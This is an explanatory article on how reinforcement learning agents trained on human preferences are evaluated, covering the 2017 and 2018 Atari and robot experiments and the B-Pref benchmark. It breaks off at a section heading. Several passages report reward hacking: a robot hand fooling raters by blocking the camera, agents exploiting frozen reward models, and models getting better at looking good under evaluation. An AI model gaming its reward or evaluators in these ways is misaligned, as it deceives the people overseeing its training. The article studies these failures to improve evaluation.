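# Informal and standardised evaluation of reinforcement learning agents trained on human preferences

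## How agents are trained on preferences, and how they can be judged

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. The sum of the rewards over an episode or a clip is the return. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Most of what people want from software, such as a tactful answer or a well-scrambled egg, has no score, and an agent trained on a rough formula for the goal often earns a high reward without achieving the goal.

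Preference training doesn't require a formula for the reward. People compare two pieces of behaviour and pick the one they prefer. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the agent then trains on those predictions. The resulting preference-trained agent can be anything from a simulated robot to a chatbot. For chatbots, the technique is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

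Developers then have to judge how good the agent is. In informal evaluation, they watch or use the agent and form an impression, with no fixed tasks, judges or scoring rule. In standardised evaluation, they give it fixed tasks and follow a scoring procedure that another team could repeat, which produces a benchmark score. The two methods can give conflicting results for the same agent. Deciding which result to trust takes some knowledge of the training, because the training determines where errors are likely to occur.

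### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) sets out the version that most later work follows. It uses two networks, the reward model and a policy that turns the agent's observations into actions. Three processes update these networks.

1. The agent acts. The reward model gives each step a predicted reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the sum.
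2. A program cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, out of the recordings and shows them to a person, the rater. The rater picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declares that the two defy comparison, in which case the pair drops out of the data.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

The processes run at the same time, so raters keep seeing the agent's current behaviour. This matters because an agent in training starts to behave in ways that the early comparisons didn't cover, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. Raters in these experiments saw less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. To make good use of the raters' time, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and sent out the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. They call this a crude approximation, and on some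 tasks it made the results worse. They asked raters to compare clips rather than score them because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing.

For chatbots, people compare two responses to the same prompt instead of two clips. The agent starts as a language model trained on web text, and developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from that starting point. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that without the penalty, models often end up producing nonsense that the reward model scores highly. Developers of language models also tend to run the steps one after another, so the reward model is least accurate on the kinds of responses the agent learns to produce during training.

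### From choices to scores

A rater supplies a choice and the agent needs a number. The bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 and a close relative of the Elo ratings in chess. Write $R_A$ for the predicted return of clip A, the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

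If clip A has a predicted return of 2 and clip B a predicted return of 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the cross-entropy loss over all comparisons as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\, \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

The two $\mu$ values represent the rater's answer. They are 1 for the preferred option and 0 for the other, or 0.5 each for a tie. In the example, a rater who picks A adds 0.31 to the loss and a rater who picks B adds 1.31, so a surprising choice changes the network more than an expected one.

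The formula uses only the difference between the returns. Returns of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so a reward model's raw score has no natural zero and can't show by itself whether a behaviour is good. The formula also implies that raters make mistakes only when the returns are close, since a gap of 10 gives a probability above 99.99%. Real raters make mistakes on easy pairs too. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 95%.

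Lambert raises a deeper objection to the single scale in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF. The theory behind such scores assumes stable, consistent preferences, whereas people's preferences drift, depend on how the question is framed, and mix tone, honesty, length and taste. Comparisons also record which option won but not by how much. In an example from Casper and colleagues, behaviour A is always worth 1, while behaviour B is worth 10, but raters recognise B's value only 40% of the time and otherwise count it as 0. B is worth at least 4 on average, yet raters pick A in six comparisons out of ten, so a reward model that fits those choices will rank A higher.

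### Why there is usually nothing to check against

Christiano and colleagues describe two ways to evaluate such an agent. If the test environment has a true reward (a programmed score that defines success), they can hide it from the agent during training and add it up afterwards. A program can even use the true reward to answer the comparison questions, and *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) reviews work with these simulated teachers. If there is no true reward, Christiano and colleagues state the goal in words, have a person judge how well the agent fulfils it, and publish videos, the best known of which shows a simulated robot doing a backflip. They add that the method would be useful in practice when there is no true reward. Agents can therefore be scored against a true reward mainly in environments where preference training isn't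 needed.

The reward model's own score is a poor substitute, because training is designed to push that score up. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example. A generator has three possible outputs; the first two each turn up 49% of the time and the third 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature that the third output has in abundance, so the three rewards come to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly, but an agent that maximises it will produce the third every time. Its average reward then rises from 0.55 to 0.64 while average acceptability falls from 0.74 to 0.40. Training so hard that the score rises while the underlying quality falls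 is called overoptimisation, and researchers have since traced its curve in language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that such failures in large models rarely look like collapse; instead, the model gets better at looking good under evaluation.

Developers can also test the reward model directly by counting how often it correctly predicts human preferences in comparisons it did not train on. Lambert calls the result "a proxy for a proxy". It measures how well the model classifies a fixed set of pairs, but an agent in training soon behaves in ways that any fixed set does not cover.

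The remaining option is fresh human judgement of the finished agent, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. This is an improvement because the new raters see the behaviour that training produced. But Casper and colleagues observe that human approval is then both the training signal and the evaluation signal, so the two will tend to fail in the same ways. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Position* that abstract qualities have no directly observable scores that everybody accepts, and that evaluators have to argue for a measurement from several partial kinds of evidence.

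### Who judges, and how fixed the procedure is

The terms "informal" and "standardised" blur two separate questions: whether a person or a program does the judging, and how much of the procedure (the tasks, the criteria, and the rule for turning judgements into a result) was specified in advance. A human evaluation can be standardised and an automatic one informal, though people often assume the opposite.

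| | The tester decides along the way | Partly fixed | Fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A person judges** | watching videos; expert vibe checks | public votes | paid pairwise ratings |
| **A program judges** | – | model judges whose instructions vary | scripted tests; hidden true reward |

Watching videos is an informal way to evaluate an agent because usually nothing determines which clips the viewer sees or what counts as success. A developer could show the best of fifty clips or the first one recorded. The equivalent for language models is the vibe check, in which a tester tries the model and forms an impression. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes experienced staff spending significant time with each new model before launch, and acknowledges that this involves "judgment and taste". Ordinary users do vibe checks too. *From Feelings to Metrics*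 (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) defines the practice as one in which testers adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answers. That freedom lets testers find things nobody thought to test for, but it also means a second tester may be unable to repeat the check.

Paid pairwise ratings also use human judgement, but the organiser can fix the sample of tasks, the written instructions and the rule for counting wins, so another team could repeat the study with the same materials. Public votes fall between informal and standardised evaluation. On Arena, a website that ranks language models, visitors compare two models' answers and choose one or declare a tie. The site sets how people vote and how the ranking is calculated, while visitors decide what to ask and what they value in an answer.

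In the bottom row, a scripted test sets the task and a program checks the outcome, or a hidden true reward scores every step of a game or simulation. Using a program to evaluate agents doesn't guarantee a standard procedure. Many evaluations now rely on a model judge, a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines how three papers used such judges on the same well-known set of summaries, which human raters had scored for fluency from 1 to 5. One paper added irrelevant material to the original definition of fluency, another wrote its own definition, and the third gave the judge none. The papers also used different scales, including 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, so their measurements were hardly the same.

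### Reliability, bias and blind spots

An evaluation can go wrong in different ways, and they call for different remedies.

A measurement is reliable if repeating it would give the same answer. A rater who prefers one response on Monday and the other on Friday is unreliable if nothing has changed in between. Jacobs and Wallach, in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), define test–retest reliability with the same condition, which is hard to establish for preferences. Jessica (2025), in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, expects people's sense of how a chatbot ought to behave to shift as they learn what chatbots can do, so a changed verdict may reflect a real change in preference. Disagreement between people is similarly ambiguous. Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three language-model projects,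 some between raters and some between raters and researchers, where chance agreement on a two-way choice would be 50%. Some of the disagreement is carelessness, and some is probably a real difference in taste that the usual training methods treat as noise.

Bias is a consistent error in one direction, as when raters give higher marks to answers that sound confident, whether or not they are right. Hiring more raters of the same kind averages out random errors but does not reduce the bias. In practice, it can make matters worse, because the smaller error bars make a wrong estimate look more reliable.

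A blind spot is a failure that the method cannot detect. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Its raters saw flat images of a three-dimensional scene, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked the same in the images as moving towards the object. A clip from the side would have shown the failure, however many clips the raters had already seen from the original camera.

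The main reason to judge the same agent in more than one way is that disagreement can reveal errors. When two methods disagree on the same question about the same agent, at least one of them is wrong, and researchers can investigate. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two methods can share a bias or miss the same problems. Early studies supported the use of model judges by showing that their scores correlate with human ones, but Chehbouni and colleagues reply that the human scores may themselves be faulty, with vague instructions and criteria that raters understood differently.

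### Mixed rewards in current models

In 2017, simulated robots and game-playing agents learned their goals only from human comparisons. Developers of today's language models combine learned rewards with automatically checked ones, in which a program tests whether a mathematical answer matches or a piece of code runs correctly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, because flattery has no effect on a program that runs tests. It reserves learned rewards for things like open-ended helpfulness. Agents can exploit checkable rewards too. NVIDIA's report on its language model *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes deleting the later history of code repositories so that the agent could not look up the official fix.

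According to the same report, NVIDIA first trained the model on many kinds of automatically checked tasks, then trained more than ten specialist versions, including one for chat that learned from a reward model, and finally trained a single model to imitate the specialists. NVIDIA found that larger and more capable models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, and built a bigger reward model in response. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that chat prompts and mathematics problems could share one learned reward model and that the trained model kept its gains in mathematics, so even a mathematics score may partly reflect learned preferences. Test results for chatbots from 2025 or 2026 reflect their whole training process, and how much preference training contributed is usually unknown.

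## Hidden game scores and videos of a backflip: the 2017 experiments

The agents that Christiano and colleagues trained in 2017 are easier to interpret than a modern chatbot because comparisons between video clips were meant to be their only source of information about the goal. Some controlled simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and others played Atari video games. Fifteen of the tasks came with a programmed score and three did not, so the paper contains both a standardised and an informal evaluation of one training method.

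### Two definitions of success

Where a true reward exists, Christiano and colleagues call the evaluation "quantitative". A reward function $r$ generates a person's preferences if the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 whenever the rewards in clip 1 add up to more:

$$\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \sum_t r(o^1_t, a^1_t) > \sum_t r(o^2_t, a^2_t)$$

Here $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and the action at step $t$. If this condition holds, the agent "ought to receive a high total reward according to *r*". When there is no such function, the paper calls the evaluation "qualitative".

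A rater who cared about something other than the score could train an agent perfectly to their own taste, and the agent would still score badly. To prevent this, the researchers wrote instructions that described each score in words. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, raters had to look first at whether its centre moved to the right, and then at how high it was. The researchers also removed the penalty for large torques (turning forces at the joints) from the standard robot tasks, because viewers can't see torques. The hidden score therefore measures whether an agent can learn a goal that raters were instructed to follow, not what they would have wanted without instructions.

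### The scored tasks

The raters, mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, made 700 comparisons for each of eight robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven games. Christiano and colleagues compared the results with those of agents trained on a simulated teacher's error-free answers and agents trained directly on the true reward. Later benchmarks gave simulated teachers human-like errors.

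On the robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning. Human comparisons were generally between half as useful and just as useful as simulated ones. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human comparisons worked clearly better. The instructions for Ant told people to prioritise standing upright over speed, which turned out to be a good way to teach walking. The ordinary reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The advantage probably came from this rule, and a simulated teacher applying it might have done as well.

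Agents trained on 1,400 simulated comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. One reviewer for NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, objected that this shouldn't happen, since the comparisons contain only part of the information in the reward. The authors attribute the result to the reward model giving credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later, so that the agent gets useful signals sooner. The reviewer found this unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis.

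The Atari results were more mixed. With simulated teachers, agents matched or approached ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong, caught up slowly in Seaquest and Qbert, and never caught up in Space Invaders and Breakout. Human feedback usually worked as well as simulated feedback or slightly worse. It worked better in Enduro, a racing game, where an agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes another car and so has little reward to learn from. Human raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and their agent beat the one trained on the true score. In Qbert, where the player changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them, the agent with human feedback never got past the first level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* suggests that this may be because short clips of Qbert are confusing to judge.

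Deciding whether these scores counted as success still took judgement. Christiano and colleagues describe agents that reached 20 points in Breakout as substantially improved. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), who also co-wrote that paper, told the public in *Learning through human feedback* that the method "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout. Both descriptions are defensible. In the follow-up study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) list an average Breakout score of 38 for an expert game tester and 310 for an agent that trained on the true reward with the help of the tester's recordings.

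### One run against three or five

Each human-feedback curve in the 2017 paper comes from a single training run. The other curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on the games. Relying on single runs makes the comparison much weaker than it looks, because results in reinforcement learning depend heavily on chance. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes an eight-month attempt to rebuild the method. On a toy task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, settings he had thought were fine succeeded in only one run out of three.

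Suppose that individual runs vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Even if human and simulated feedback are equally good, the gap between one run and an average of five then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 1.1\,\sigma$$

With five runs on each side, it would be about $0.63\,\sigma$. A single run also gives no estimate of $\sigma$ for human feedback, which is probably larger than for simulated feedback because the raters vary too. Hopper's progress was irregular because one contractor didn't follow the usual labelling schedule. On two of the robot tasks, an author gave the feedback because time was short, so those curves are little evidence of how well non-expert feedback works. In 2021, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues criticised the whole field for comparing average scores from a few runs while ignoring the statistical uncertainty.

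The finding that human feedback comes close to simulated feedback is fairly well supported, because it recurs across most of the fifteen tasks. The evidence for which kind of feedback works better on a particular task is much weaker. In later experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, human feedback beat simulated feedback only in BeamRider, and the two did about equally well in Enduro and Qbert. Those agents used a different learning algorithm and also learned from recordings of expert play, so their results don't show that the earlier ones were flukes.

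The learning algorithm alone can make a large difference to scores. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents using simulated teachers and no expert recordings, then compared the agents' scores with the corresponding scores from 2017. They attribute the differences to the switch from one standard algorithm, A2C, to another, DQN.

| Game | 2017 agents (A2C, 5,500 comparisons) | 2018 agents (DQN, 6,800 comparisons) |
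|---|---:|---:|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

An agent trained on human preferences scored 0 on Enduro in 2017, but a different algorithm reached superhuman play with a similar number of comparisons. Without the second result, the score of 0 could easily have been mistaken for a failure of preference learning.

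### How an environment can give the goal away

Hiding the score makes for a fair test only if the agent can't discover the goal another way. Atari games display the score on the screen, so Christiano and colleagues covered it with a black background, along with BeamRider's count of enemy ships and Enduro's speedometer. The timing of an episode's end can also reveal information about the goal, though less obviously.

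In the standard Hopper task, the episode ends when the robot falls over. If a reward model has learned nothing and predicts 0.1 for every step, a robot that falls after 20 steps collects a total of 2, while one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects 100. The agent will learn to stay upright, and its score will improve, although the raters' choices contributed nothing. If the model predicts −0.1 for every step instead, the agent will learn to fall as quickly as possible. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks, includes a simpler version of this problem, in which the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or step into a state that ends the episode. The agent should stay if the reward is 1 per step and leave if it is −1.

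Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine whether the reward should be positive or negative, because they don't fix its zero point. In an environment with this leak, an agent's score may therefore depend on an arbitrary detail of how the programmers scaled the reward. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for reward learning, an algorithm can solve two popular test tasks, MountainCar and CartPole, by learning only the reward's sign. By default, the library blocks preference training when episodes vary in length.

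Christiano and colleagues removed the leak in two ways. In the robot tasks, they replaced the early ending with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, and the agent had to learn about the penalty from the comparisons. In the games, they still restarted play after a loss, but they hid lost lives and endings from the agent, so it saw one continuous episode.

The fix had a side effect in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air. Agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained with the same fix never learned to resurface. Running out of air carried a small penalty, but the agents more than made up for it by spending the extra time shooting enemies. When given recordings of expert play, they scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for an agent that had the same recordings and trained on the true reward. Yet OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) says that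 agents "learn to value oxygen", alongside an animation of a Seaquest agent with a bar showing predicted human approval. Both accounts may be right, since the agents were different, but one animation can't show how widely the claim holds.

### Three behaviours without a score

Christiano and colleagues also taught three behaviours for which they had no reward function, and gave the feedback themselves. Hopper, a simulated robot, learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour. In Enduro, they used roughly 1,300 comparisons to train the agent to keep level with other cars instead of overtaking them, the usual goal. The evidence for all three behaviours consists of brief descriptions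 and videos.

A video of the backflip is good evidence that the method can work. Anyone can recognise a backflip, and a robot moving at random is very unlikely to perform several in a row and land upright each time. The researchers wanted to show that people can teach a behaviour without writing a formula for it, and one clear success strongly supports that claim.

The video is much weaker evidence of reliability. If a robot landed only half its flips, one three-flip clip in eight would still show three clean landings, and a person who looked through twenty such clips would have a 93% chance of finding at least one. Christiano and colleagues write that Hopper learned to flip "consistently", and nothing suggests they searched for a lucky clip, but a viewer can't check. A viewer also can't tell how many training runs failed, or whether a contractor could have taught the same trick. The same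 people chose the goal, trained the agent, judged the result and selected the recordings.

The written account of the Enduro agent is more useful in this respect because it includes a failure. The car stays almost exactly level with others for "a substantial fraction of the episode", but changes in the background disrupt this. The researchers could have measured that fraction, and they could have counted clean landings in a hundred attempted backflips across several training runs. Counting successes is often much easier than writing a reward that an agent can learn from, so a standardised test was possible even without a training reward.

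OpenAI did make one direct comparison. Its researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip, which rewards backward rotation and gives more reward when the robot is high off the ground. The robot trained on this function also did backflips, but OpenAI judged them "a lot less elegant" and published the two animations side by side. Scoring both robots with the function would not have shown which was more elegant, because it would favour the robot trained on it. A fairer test would have been to show unlabelled clips from several runs to people with no stake in the result.

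### Endless rallies in Pong

Watching agents play also helped to explain their behaviour when a score was available. To test whether feedback must continue during training, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons from simulated teachers at the start. The resulting agents performed poorly. In Pong, recordings showed that some of them had learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely.

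No one could have seen this from the score alone, because an agent that never finishes a rally scores zero, and so does one that wins and loses equally often. The length of the video also matters. The raters' Atari clips lasted 1.7 seconds, and almost any clip that short from an endless rally looks like competent play.

The recordings did not establish what caused the rallies. Leike and colleagues describe them as reward hacking. In their account, once feedback stops, the reward model can overestimate the value of unfamiliar situations, and the agent then favours those situations. Christiano and colleagues emphasise that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Comparing the predicted rewards during a rally with those for a winning shot would help to distinguish the two explanations.

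### Comparing predicted and true returns

Another of the NIPS reviewers had asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. Ibarz and colleagues investigated this in nine Atari games. Their main agents began by imitating expert play and then trained on up to 6,800 comparisons, mostly from simulated teachers. A low game score could have four causes:

- The reward model fits the comparisons badly.
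- The agent fails to maximise the predicted reward.
- The raters make mistakes.
- The raters want something other than points.

To tell these apart, Ibarz and colleagues stopped updating a trained agent and its reward model, then let the agent play. They divided the play into stretches of 25 steps and of 1,000 steps, and plotted each stretch's predicted return against its true return. Since a reward model's scale is arbitrary, a perfect model would put all the points on a straight line, whatever the line's slope or intercept.

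With simulated teachers, predicted returns generally followed the true returns well, especially over 1,000 steps. Human feedback produced a coarser model in Qbert. Over short stretches it didn't distinguish between covering one tile and covering two, though this hardly mattered over long stretches. In Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge, the models trained on human feedback didn't match the score. Raters in Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, the rater punished deaths, which cost no points, and the agent became passive. Mistakes in 5% to 10% of the labels made the problem worse in that game.

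These agents scored badly partly because they learned what their raters taught them, and the raters tried to coach them towards good play instead of reporting which clip was better. Similar coaching had apparently helped in Enduro in 2017, but here it trapped agents in repetitive behaviour. A game score can show that something went wrong, but the plots and the raters' choices were needed to trace the problem to the goal the agents had been taught.

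The reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to how well the agent would play. In Enduro, the prediction error was more than four times the lowest achievable value, yet the agent played at a superhuman level. Points accumulate continuously in that game, so nearly identical clips differ by a point. The model missed those small differences but learned that crashes are bad. By contrast, a small correction to Rahtz's reward model stopped the agent from learning, although the model's accuracy looked exactly the same as before.

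The plots also have weaknesses. For simulated feedback, Ibarz and colleagues used the most successful run, and for human feedback they had only one run. The plots cover only the situations that the trained agent encountered.

### Training a new agent on a frozen reward model

In a harder test, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. No new agent did significantly better than the originals, although a fixed reward model should be easier to learn from than one that is still changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Their predicted returns rose during training while their game scores collapsed, because they had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model.

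In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model trained on simulated feedback had looked sound in the plots. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that some reward models predict the total reward over a long stretch correctly but mistime individual rewards, and that an agent can exploit this. They found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. When feedback continues, raters see the exploit soon after it appears and mark it down. An agent's good score is therefore weak evidence that its reward model is sound, because raters may have been steering the agent away from the model's errors.

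McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied the problem in more detail. In Half-Cheetah, they kept the number of simulated comparisons fixed and varied how long the original agent trained while the reward model was learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps. More training made the original agent better but the new agents worse. They hypothesise that a skilled agent supplies mostly clips of good behaviour, so the model learns little about the difference between bad and mediocre behaviour, which a new agent needs in order to improve. The problem doesn't affect a developer who wants only the original agent. For anyone who plans to reuse the reward model, McKinney and colleagues recommend retraining as a regular part of evaluation.

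*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies this test to a method that corrects faulty reward functions. New agents reached near-optimal performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, though, performance worsened when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used.

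## B-Pref: a benchmark with simulated human judges

McKinney and colleagues could train fifty new agents for each setting they compared in Half-Cheetah because a program, rather than a person, answered the comparison questions. Researchers had used such simulated teachers since 2017, but results were hard to compare across papers because there was no common set of tests. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) proposed one, with four tasks, six simulated teachers and a rule for scoring the agents. The benchmark specifies every part of the evaluation in advance, including the mistakes the simulated teachers make.

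### Why a program replaced the raters

Lee and colleagues call real human input ideal but impractical. People answer too slowly for researchers to try out many algorithms, and nobody can observe their true reward functions. A simulated judge answers immediately and can repeat its answers exactly. Comparing two algorithms under six teachers, with ten runs each and 1,000 questions per run, takes 120,000 answers for a single task. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, later collected about 280,000 answers from 2,033 people to test one algorithm on three tasks.

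Most earlier simulated teachers never made mistakes, which Lee and colleagues considered unrealistic. Their alternative did not become the norm, and in 2024 Metcalf and colleagues wrote that most research in the field still relied on simulated labels, mainly perfect ones. Protocols from 2025 and 2026 vary. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* relied on simulations, while Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues recruited people to judge clips of a small grid-world game for *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (last revised in April 2026).

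### How the simulated teacher answers

The teacher has access to the true reward and chooses between clips A and B with an extended version of the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta S_A}}{e^{\beta S_A} + e^{\beta S_B}}, \qquad S = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in a clip and $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$. The teacher picks at random when the constant $\beta$ is 0, and comes closer to always picking the clip with the higher $S$ as $\beta$ grows. The constant $\gamma$ sets how short-sighted the teacher is. When $\gamma$ is 1, every step counts equally, and at lower values the early steps count for less.

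Suppose clip A earns rewards of 3, 0 and 0, and clip B earns 0, 0 and 2. If the rewards are simply added, A wins by 3 to 2. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the last step counts in full, the middle step counts half and the first step a quarter, so B wins by 2 to 0.75. Lee and colleagues included this setting to imitate people who mostly remember the end of a clip. B-Pref's clips last 25 or 50 steps. With the chosen $\gamma$ of 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight.

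If both clips earn less than a minimum return, the program skips the question. If the two returns differ by less than a set margin, it declares a tie. Otherwise it picks a clip and then, with probability $\epsilon$, reports the other one instead. The minimum and the margin are each a tenth of the current agent's average return over a stretch as long as the clip, so they rise as the agent improves. For an agent that averages 400 points in 1,000 steps, the average return over 50 steps is 20 points, so the minimum and the margin for a 50-step clip are both 2 points.

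Five of B-Pref's six teachers each differ from a perfect teacher in one way. The last column shows how they would judge the example, with a threshold of 2 where one applies.

| Teacher | Setting | Answer for clips A (3, 0, 0) and B (0, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | no errors ($\beta \to \infty$) | A |
| Stochastic | $\beta = 1$ | A in 73% of cases |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | A in 90% of cases |
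| Skip | minimum return | A, because its return of 3 exceeds the minimum |
| Equal | margin for ties | a tie |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | A, by 2.43 to 2 |

Lee and colleagues scaled the thresholds to the agent because reward sizes differ between tasks, but they set $\beta$ to 1 everywhere. If every reward in the example were ten times larger, the stochastic teacher would pick A more than 99.99% of the time. The same $\beta$ can therefore produce a noisy teacher on one task and a nearly perfect one on another.

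All six simulated teachers also base their preferences on the programmed goal. B-Pref has no setting that simulates a rater with a different goal, such as the people in the Pong experiments who cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring.

### Tasks, algorithms and results

In two of the tasks, simulated robots called Walker and Quadruped learn to walk. In the other two, a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a target. The agents receive readings such as joint positions instead of camera images, and the true reward gives frequent feedback on progress. Lee and colleagues chose these conditions so that difficulties with vision and exploration would not affect the results.

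Lee and colleagues compared two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is the method of Christiano and colleagues with a newer learning algorithm, PPO. PEBBLE, from 2021, first explores without any goal, so that the teacher has varied behaviour to compare in the first clips. It also stores its past experience and recalculates the rewards whenever the reward model changes, which lets it learn more from each step. To make the comparison fair, they gave both algorithms the exploration phase.

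The score is the normalised return:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average true return after preference training}}{\text{average true return after training on the true reward}}$$

A score of 1 means that the agent lost nothing by learning from comparisons. For the robot arm, Lee and colleagues measured the success rate instead. Random behaviour has no fixed score on the normalised scale. If an agent earns 550 points and the comparison agent earns 900, the normalised return is 0.61, but if random behaviour earns 200, the agent has made only half the improvement from random to fully trained performance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues subtract the random agent's return from both numbers, so 0 always means no better than chance.

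PEBBLE beat PrefPPO in most of the environments, with the largest gains on the robot arm. Both did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did badly with the Stochastic and Mistake teachers, which sometimes give wrong answers. The poor results with the Stochastic teacher are a little surprising, since its answers follow the formula used to train the reward model. They probably arose because random answers carry less information and the number of questions was limited. Lee and colleagues also tried a remedy from 2017, training the reward model as if some answers were random, but it barely helped against mistakes.

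On Quadruped, agents learned better from teachers that declared ties or skipped questions than from the Oracle, which must always choose. Lee and colleagues also found that, on Quadruped, asking about the clips on which the reward model was least certain worked better than choosing clips at random, even though it produced more ties. A similar way of choosing clips had sometimes made results worse in the 2017 experiments, and both studies used so few tasks that it's hard to say when this approach helps.

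### Ten runs for every score

The same algorithm can succeed or fail depending on the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the network's starting weights. Lee and colleagues trained ten agents with different seeds for each combination of task, algorithm and teacher, and reported the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores.

If eight runs score 0.05, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.82, 0.87, 0.88 and 0.91, the one failed run lowers the ordinary mean to 0.72. The interquartile mean, which uses only the middle four scores, is 0.81. It is steadier than the ordinary mean and uses more of the data than the median, but it would still be 0.81 if the two lowest runs had both scored zero. A developer who can do only one training run would want to know that a quarter of runs fail in that case, so it helps that Lee and colleagues also published ordinary means.

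They reported the uncertainty as bootstrap confidence intervals. A program draws ten times at random from the ten scores, allowing repeats, and calculates the interquartile mean of the draws. It repeats this many times, and the confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of those means. When a result combines several tasks, a stratified bootstrap draws separately within each task so that every task keeps its weight.

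These methods can't make up for having very few runs. Three results allow only ten different bootstrap samples, none of which can include an outcome that didn't occur in those runs. If training fails one time in five, 51% of three-run experiments will contain no failures, compared with 11% of ten-run experiments. Comparisons between algorithms are also unreliable. If two identical algorithms with this failure rate get three runs each, 58% of the time one will fail more often than the other purely by chance.

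The scores may also be too high, regardless of the number of runs. Lee and colleagues tuned each algorithm's settings separately for each task, which is much harder without a true reward to tune on.

### Simulated and human answers compared

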